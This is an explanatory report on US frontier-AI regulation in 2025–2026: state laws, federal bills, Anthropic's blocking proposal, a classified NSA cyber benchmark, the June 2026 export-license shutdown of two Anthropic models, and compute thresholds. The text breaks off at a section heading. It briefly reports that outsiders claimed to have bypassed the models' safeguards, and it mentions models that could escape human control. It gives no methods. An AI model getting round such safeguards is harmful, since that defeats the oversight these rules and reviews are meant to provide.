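Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments in that report. They must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the results affect the decision to release it.

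SB 53 does not set the framework's thresholds or require a company to hold back a model that exceeds one. If the company in the example is large, it can release its model as long as its framework allows this and it reports the assessment honestly. If the framework forbids the release, releasing the model anyway would be a violation, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million. But the company may change the framework first, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute gives no official the power to block the model, and a developer with less than $500 million in revenue does not have to publish the test result.

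The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The amended law drops the ban, so the company in the example could still release its model in New York. The law largely follows California's definitions, including the 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds, and takes effect in January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

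Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so the Illinois law also seems to leave the release decision with the developer. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can, and it argues that these laws hold developers to their safety commitments. They do so when a developer leaves its commitments unchanged, but are much less effective if it rewrites them when a model crosses a capability threshold.

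California may soon go further. On November 18, 2026, the state released recommendations for state-set baseline safety standards and emergency shutdowns, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The recommendations are not law, but if adopted, the state would choose the threshold instead of the company.

### The Great American AI Act and Anthropic's proposal

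In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft is 269 pages long, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it covered topics from AI literacy to international standards, but the rules for frontier models mattered most to many developers.

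The draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized", according to a document from Trahan's office reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the federal version had kept the states' approach, the company in the example could still have released its model. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted "somewhat stronger federal authorities" and a narrower override of state law.

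Six days after the draft appeared, Anthropic asked for much stronger powers. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* announced a plan that combines disclosure and outside testing with a government power to stop dangerous releases. The plan covers models that could enable biological weapons or major cyberattacks, escape human control, or automate dangerous research. The company wrote that when a model poses such risks, "the government should have the legal authority to block or deter its deployment", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026).

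Quartz (2026) reports that the compute threshold would be 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the EU's and a tenth of the figure in the state laws. Independent evaluation would be mandatory. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the idea to the rules for cars, airplanes and drugs. He wrote in an essay, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed".

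Under Anthropic's plan, the government could stop the example company's model, or order the company to withdraw it, based on an evaluation's findings. OpenAI's federal blueprint, published eight days earlier, is weaker on this point because, as Khan points out, its evaluator could not block a deployment. Anthropic's plan falls short of a license if a company may go ahead unless the government objects, but the difference would be small if officials reviewed every evaluation before release. Anthropic (2026) writes that it is more confident about some parts of the framework than others and that the discipline of evaluating frontier AI is young.

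### The FRONTIER Act's three sizes of developer

Obernolte and Trahan replaced their draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, said in a statement from Obernolte's office that advice from researchers and civil society had produced a better bill. The act keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below them.

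| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Transparency report, incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed organization |

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes another co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, saying the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models.

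A large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model without registering, so registration looks a little like a license. But to register, the company only has to file its owners' names and some contact details, and pay a fee. The bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a complete filing.

The auditor checks each year whether the company follows its own framework. The licensed assessor, an "independent verification organization", carries out the continuous assessment and must also judge whether the framework is good enough. The standard is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is.

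A model expected to bring $30 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, would pass because its expected loss is $10 billion. It would fail if its expected benefits were only $5 billion. The standard therefore allows more danger from more useful models. It also requires estimates of rare disasters that nobody has good data on, and the bill doesn't explain how to weigh deaths against economic gains.

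### A dangerous test result under the FRONTIER Act

If the company in the example is very large, it would first apply its own framework, which must contain risk thresholds and explain how test results affect release and internal use. Under the House text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days. The bill doesn't set the thresholds itself, so those requirements could be strict or lenient.

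Releasing the model in violation of the framework would be illegal. The company could owe up to $1 million a day, and the US attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. But as in California, the company could change its framework and publish a justification within 30 days. If the framework allows the release, the company publishes its transparency report and releases the model.

The outside assessor can object to a release but can't stop it. If it approved a company's safeguards and later decides that a new model makes them inadequate, it has seven days to send a supplemental report to the company and the Under Secretary. The company then has seven days to say what it will do, and the assessor has another seven to give an opinion on the company's response. The model can stay on the market throughout. The bill sets no clear penalty for a company that responds on time but rejects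 the advice, though the Under Secretary's rules might make some corrections compulsory.

An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, or restrict it to certain users. An order also covers modified copies and, usually, later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

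How broadly the Secretary could suspend models depends on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, this definition would let the Secretary suspend any model that poses such a risk today, even if the disaster might be years away. A court might well read the word more narrowly. Bureau of AI makes a related complaint about emergency powers in general, which is that a law can authorize a shutdown without anyone knowing what evidence should trigger it.

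The bill's wording on weapons could also cause problems because it counts only assistance that is "not publicly available", while California's law refers to expert-level assistance. A company could argue that its model adds no risk because a competitor's public model already gives the same help. The bill excludes information that people can find in sources other than AI models. This suggests that its drafters did not want competitors' models to count as public sources, but the main definition doesn't say so.

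The Secretary could use the emergency power as soon as the bill became law, but the assessments would take much longer. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the Under Secretary licensed the first assessor when the rules were due that September, the largest developers would have until September 2028 to hire one. Until then, the Secretary would have to rely on incident reports, companies' own summaries and whatever the government could find out itself.

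The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Trump administration's suspension of an Anthropic model would have had to follow this procedure if it was based on such a risk.

A separate House bill from July by the California Democrat Ted Lieu concerns emergency shutdown orders. Such orders also leave a release lawful until the government acts, so a bad test result alone would not keep the model off the market.

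### The Senate's duty of care

In September, the Senate seemed like it might move ahead of the House. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

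The Senate negotiators' main idea was a duty of care, which would make companies responsible for designing safe products, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that the Secretary of Commerce could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The senators were still discussing how far the accompanying power to block unsafe models should go.

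The company in the example would face more uncertainty here than under the FRONTIER Act. Releasing the model without adequate safeguards could breach the duty of care even if the company had followed its framework exactly. "Reasonable" is a flexible standard, and a company might learn what it requires only when the Secretary or a judge disagrees with the company's interpretation. If the Secretary could demand proof before every release and make the company wait, the duty would work much like a license. If the Secretary could demand proof only after release, the duty would be closer to ordinary product liability with a faster remedy.

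The senators also disagreed about who should run the tests. According to Stan, Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other outside groups asked for more in a September 16 letter to the Senate, calling for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They wanted these checks before internal deployment as well as public release, because that summer's incidents had involved unreleased models.

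No bill followed within the week, and no text appears to be public as of early December.

### Rival plans in the House

Two competing House plans appeared on November 19. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, another bipartisan proposal.

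The outline combines safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks with fines and an emergency power. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says the government could stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy says companies should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used. Companies might therefore have to satisfy someone before release, but a power reserved for emergencies suggests that most releases could go ahead without permission. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

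### Which threshold would apply

The two House plans differ most clearly on state law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed this at the three state laws, according to Lori Trahan's office. The bill would also stop states from requiring outside approval before release to reduce catastrophic risk, which would rule out most state licenses for frontier models. The SAFE AI Act would instead set a minimum that states could exceed.

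This affects which companies have to do more than publish a basic report. A startup with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would count as large under the FRONTIER Act but not under California's law. An established software company with $2 billion in yearly revenue that had spent $600 million on AI, including one frontier model, would count as large only under California's law, which requires large companies to publish and follow a safety framework. If the FRONTIER Act replaced that law, the software company would only have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Under the SAFE AI Act, California could keep its own threshold.

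The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but only Congress could lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the bill would not cover those models, and states would have little room to impose their own audits or reporting rules.

### Where each one stood in early December 2026

| Law or proposal | Status | Could the company release the model? | Who could stop it |
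|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Only if the remaining risk was reasonable | A court |
| SB 53 | In force | Yes, if its framework allows it | No official under this law |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Yes, on similar terms | No official under this law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Apparently yes | Apparently only the developer |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, replaced in July | Apparently yes | Unclear |
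| Anthropic's proposal | Company proposal | Yes, unless the government blocks it | The government |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee; update announced | Yes, if its framework allows it and there is no emergency order | Secretary of Commerce, or a court if the company breaks its framework |
| Lieu's bill | Bill | Yes, until a shutdown order | The federal government |
| Senate draft | Unpublished | Undecided | The government, subject to a court challenge |
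| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Apparently yes, except in an emergency | The government, in an emergency |

In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the FRONTIER Act's introduction and its referral to two committees, both on July 23. The bill does not appear to have received a vote since. If the outgoing Congress does not pass it by January 3, 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The state laws remain in place in the meantime, so whether a company counts as a large frontier developer still depends on its yearly revenue rather than its spending on AI.

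## The classified cyber threshold and the export licenses of June 2026

While Congress debated audits and blocking powers, the Trump administration acted on its own in June 2026. It issued an executive order directing agencies to set a classified threshold for AI models' hacking abilities and inviting companies to let the government examine models above it. Ten days later, the Department of Commerce used export-control law to require a license for foreign access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide.

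### A threshold set by the NSA

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision and must consult other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may learn its model's results without the test becoming public.

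The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and can help the government choose those partners. The aim is to let organizations such as hospitals, banks and utilities fix their weaknesses early. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public might have to wait longer.

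An unsigned draft allowed up to 90 days of access, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The period reportedly shrank after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Section 3(c) states that nothing in Section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this doesn't stop an agency from using a licensing power it already has under a statute. Section 5 expressly preserves such powers, and the Commerce Department already had one.

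President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used public compute thresholds instead. It required companies to report on safety tests and security measures for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies did not have to hand over the model or delay its release. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

A company could tell from its own training plan whether Biden's rule applied, but under Trump's order it has to ask the government. Suppose one company uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that is excellent at breaking into networks, and another uses 3 × 10²⁶ to train one that is mediocre at it. Biden's rule would have covered only the second model, while a sensible cyber threshold would cover only the first.

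*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the benchmark a better basis for reviewing models than Biden's order because it can measure when a model has become dangerous. That seems right in principle, but outsiders can't check whether this benchmark does so. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that excelled at designing biological weapons but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

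The Congressional Research Service also points out that major developers might decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It adds that government systems would hold sensitive details about the models, which could attract hackers.

### How two Anthropic models went offline

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and gave access only to selected companies and agencies so they could fix flaws in their software. Two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, followed. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* describes Fable 5 as a version for the general public, with protections that blocked some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests and sent them to a different model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to users who already had restricted access.

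The government then heard that someone had found a way around the safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher raised the warning, which concerned Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive passed it on. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said another company had claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos, and that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release.

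On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit seeking government records.

The letter did not forbid Americans from using the models, but Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It therefore disabled both models for everyone. The company called the order a misunderstanding. It also said the reported weaknesses were minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls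 Directive”*.

The shutdown also affected users the government presumably wanted to help. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One (2026). The EU lost its access days after Anthropic offered it.

On June 26, Lutnick partly relaxed the requirement in a second letter, which exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. For the next few days, Mythos 5 was back in use while the public version, which had stronger safeguards, stayed offline. This makes sense if the government was relying on who the users were rather than on the model's safeguards.

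Commerce withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

### What changed the government's mind

The public record does not show what evidence satisfied the government. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for the trusted partners, but the reported passages do not describe those safeguards. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. But when the restrictions began, the administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defenses.

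These accounts describe different conditions. Anthropic might have fixed the bypass, agencies might have patched their own systems, or officials might have decided that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Another developer trying to avoid an 18-day shutdown would need to know which of these mattered, but no test score or required result appears to be public.

The classified threshold probably played no part in the decision, since it was not due until August. Commerce acted on a report that safeguards had failed, and the department named two models instead of setting a capability threshold. As Reddie points out, nobody can yet build a useful frontier model that is impossible to misuse. If one successful bypass of safeguards justifies a shutdown, the government could shut down almost any advanced model.

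### How a letter can impose a license

Export controls normally work through published rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists an item and the circumstances in which an exporter needs a license for it. BIS can act faster by sending an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a license for particular transactions, without first publishing a new rule.

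Commerce has often used these letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security. They can be a first step toward a public rule. A company that receives a letter must apply for a license and faces penalties if it goes ahead before getting one.

Mayer Brown reports that the Anthropic letter relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

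The models' reported hacking abilities give that concern a factual basis, as Mayer Brown accepts. But the letter applied to every foreign person, so it treated an accountant in Toronto the same as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The withdrawal of the controls may have left the court with little to decide.

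### Whether remote use is an export

When someone in Paris asks a model a question, the weights usually stay on a server in the United States and only the answer crosses the border. Commerce's earlier position was that such remote access is not an export. BIS said so about cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, provided that the customer did not receive the underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

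A further dispute is whether a model is something the law controls. The statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that other item. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Even that rule did not clearly extend to using a model without receiving its weights.

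The government's best argument is that access to a hosted model can be as dangerous as owning a copy, because an attacker does not need the weights if the model will write the attack. Export law also already covers some transfers that never cross a border. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", a term Lutnick used in his second letter.

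This is a good reason to change the law, but a weak basis for saying that the law already covers ordinary chatbot use. Commerce would have a stronger case if it controlled only dangerous outputs, such as working attack code. Mayer Brown suggests the letter might have had this narrower purpose. If so, requiring a license for every foreign user, including those who only wanted help with a spreadsheet, went much further than necessary.

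If Commerce's broad reading is correct, many cloud companies with foreign customers or employees could need licenses. Mayer Brown proposes that BIS publish a control with technical parameters for the models it is worried about, so that developers would at least know in advance what concerns the government.

Naming individual models also leaves a gap, which the America First Policy Institute calls the "undisclosed-models loophole". Until the June 26 exemption, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a license to use Mythos 5 but could have used a stronger, unreleased successor that the government had not named. The institute wants clarification that controls apply to any system with state-of-the-art abilities under the classified benchmark, at any stage of development.

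### A framework that the public cannot read

On August 3, a White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The executive order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When asked about publishing the framework, the official said that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

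The next day, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Only participating companies will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Some of the contents leaked. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers only frontier models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's review, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail, and limit its own employees' access.

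Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds that companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch rather than early versions, and that officials from several parts of the administration would review them. Nolan also reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology reports in *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the White House announced no agreements.

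If the leaks are accurate, the threshold no longer depends only on ability. A closed model could be covered while an open-weight model with the same benchmark score is exempt. The framework reportedly states that it does not restrict open models after their release. This exemption is odd from a security perspective, since nobody can recall those models. However, a voluntary American program would have little effect on Chinese developers even if it included open models.

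Some open-weight developers are also unhappy about the exemption because they worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

On August 7, Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, the list of participants and the legal authority for the program, then sued on September 1. Two weeks later the government released 132 pages, but almost everything of interest was redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found no public version in September, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found none in mid-October. The framework still appears to be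 secret as of early December, so nobody outside the process can say with confidence which models it covers or who the trusted partners are.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

For 18 days in June, Anthropic needed a license in the ordinary sense, because giving a foreigner access to Fable 5 without Commerce's permission was unlawful and Commerce could refuse. The requirement covered only two models from one company. It did not legally restrict Americans' access, although they lost access in practice.

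It is harder to say whether the wider system is a license. The administration says that the framework is voluntary and that its order rules out mandatory licensing. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, helped secure that clause because he feared that the largest labs would capture a licensing system. An official told Axios in June that Trump did not want to hurt the industry. The restrictions on Anthropic also fit the government's description of them as an emergency measure, since officials first asked for a pause and lifted the controls within three weeks.

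Critics think companies can no longer treat the government's requests as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the order creates a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threaten every later developer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation, also calls it a "de facto licensing regime".

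OpenAI's experience is the best evidence for the critics. Less than two weeks after the Anthropic letter, two White House offices asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had planned a broad launch but gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". In early July, the administration reportedly gave OpenAI the "green light" for a general release, and the company launched the model on July 9.

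OpenAI could apparently have refused to delay without breaking a law. But it had just seen a competitor decline a request to pause and lose two products the same month, so refusing would have been a large risk. Outsiders can't tell how much this influenced OpenAI, which might have agreed to a short delay anyway. Google also gave the government early access to a cyber model in July, though this shows only that Google cooperated.

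The current practice is therefore closer to a power to block, backed by informal requests, than to a standing license requirement. A developer that hears nothing from the government can release its model. The difference is smaller for the few companies whose models officials are watching closely, because those companies know that the government may object and that Commerce can act within hours.

In some ways, informal control is worse for developers than a formal license. A licensing statute would normally set criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that companies can now lose their main products with little notice, under criteria the public has never seen. Protect Democracy adds that the government has not named a statute authorizing the framework. Officials may not need one to ask for voluntary cooperation,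 but they need legal authority to punish a company that refuses.

Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk when Commerce restricted its models, which led to speculation that the government was singling it out. The reported security warning is a plausible alternative explanation, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate. But the president could delay one company's model and approve a competitor's, and nobody outside the process could compare the reasons.

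Both allies and opponents of Trump have raised alarm about the restrictions. In late June, Sacks warned that limiting access to advanced American models could undermine the president's own strategy for leading the world in AI, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

### The NSA as both standard-setter and judge

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) raises a separate objection, that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside the government to catch mistakes. The order is slightly ambiguous about the second role. It clearly lets the director set the threshold, but elsewhere has developers work with "the Federal Government" to find out whether a particular model is covered. The leaked plan for several officials to conduct reviews might spread some of the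 work, but it doesn't provide an outside check.

The NSA has relevant expertise, but it also has an interest in where the threshold is set. It defends government systems and uses advanced AI in its own cyber operations, and Anthropic engineers reportedly help it use Mythos against adversaries. A low threshold would give the government early access to more models that the NSA might want to use. There is no evidence that this interest has influenced the threshold, but outsiders cannot rule it out because the process is classified.

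There are good reasons to keep parts of the benchmark secret, since publishing the exact tasks could help developers train their models to pass or reveal weaknesses that attackers could exploit. These reasons apply much less to the rules for choosing trusted partners or the procedure for challenging a result.

The federation proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, although they work for the agencies whose judgments they would check. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners. Government officials would keep the final decision, and the process would take more time and money.

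*Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026) cites a more open alternative from Jake Taylor, the founding director of the Commerce office that reportedly tests models before release. Taylor wants the government to publish standardized testing tools and thinks the benefits of trusted, independent standards outweigh the risks of disclosure. Developers could then run the tests themselves before deciding whether to submit a model, and independent researchers could find errors in the tests without a security clearance.

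## Training compute and company size as stand-ins for capability

Most AI laws and bills use training compute as a stand-in for capability because a company can calculate it from its plans before the model exists. By contrast, the NSA can run its classified cyber benchmark only on an existing model. Some laws and bills also consider the company's revenue or spending. Neither compute nor money measures what a model can do, so these rules work only as long as capability correlates with them. The correlation between compute and capability weakened considerably in 2025 and 2026.

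### Why lawmakers chose compute

Models of the same type tend to become more capable with more training compute. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators can use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs, to roughly predict how capable a planned model will be. Regulators can then concentrate on the few large companies that can afford such runs. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, adds that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. It also notes that the biggest runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

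Compute is also hard to hide. Someone can copy an algorithm or a dataset onto a portable drive, but a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips and a data center that uses a lot of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make compute attractive to governments: they can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and only a few companies supply the chips.

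Few defenders of compute thresholds think the measure is accurate. Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), write that laws use compute mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

### How to calculate training compute

In symbols, the earlier approximation for language models is

C ≈ 6ND

with C for training compute, N for parameters and D for training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. To process one token, the network does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

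A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and below the 10²⁶ in the American state laws. To reach 10²⁶, the developer would have to train the same network on about 42 trillion tokens. The example is close to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to the research group Epoch AI.

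Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the parameters in use. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion per token, training it would take only 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

The formula is less useful for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and the developer may discard most attempts. A regulator would need the developer's records to know the total compute used.

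### How many models exceed the thresholds

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and another 22 that might have. Only two of its estimates exceed 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. The list stops around mid-2025, so the EU's 10²⁵ threshold must cover considerably more models by now.

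Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of models above each threshold by extrapolating trends in investment, chip prices and how many models companies release. It counts only "notable" models, such as highly cited or state-of-the-art ones, so its totals are probably too low for thresholds far behind the frontier. The forecasts for 2028 come from Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

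| Threshold | Date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | End of 2028 | – | 81 | – |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning expect the number of additional models to rise every year, which could strain regulators and burden developers whose models are far from the frontier. The count stays much more stable if the threshold moves with the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model within a factor of ten of it. But a company can't apply a moving threshold unless it knows how much compute its competitors used. A model that was dangerous enough to regulate in 2026 could also fall outside the rules by 2028 just because someone had trained one with much more compute.

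These forecasts assumed that leading models would keep needing more compute. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says this figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, replied that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because Anthropic said only "most".

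This is a serious problem for the American threshold because California requires transparency reports only for models above 10²⁶ FLOP, so it seems Anthropic could have released most of this year's Claude models without one. It also shows how little outsiders know about training compute. Four days earlier, David Sacks had objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP because it was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ he associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Most of the new Claude models were trained with less than ten times the proposed threshold.

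When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often has to estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is over it. Regulators want to use compute to predict capability, so an estimate based on capability doesn't help them, and they need the developer's own figures and a way to check them.

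### Getting more from the same compute

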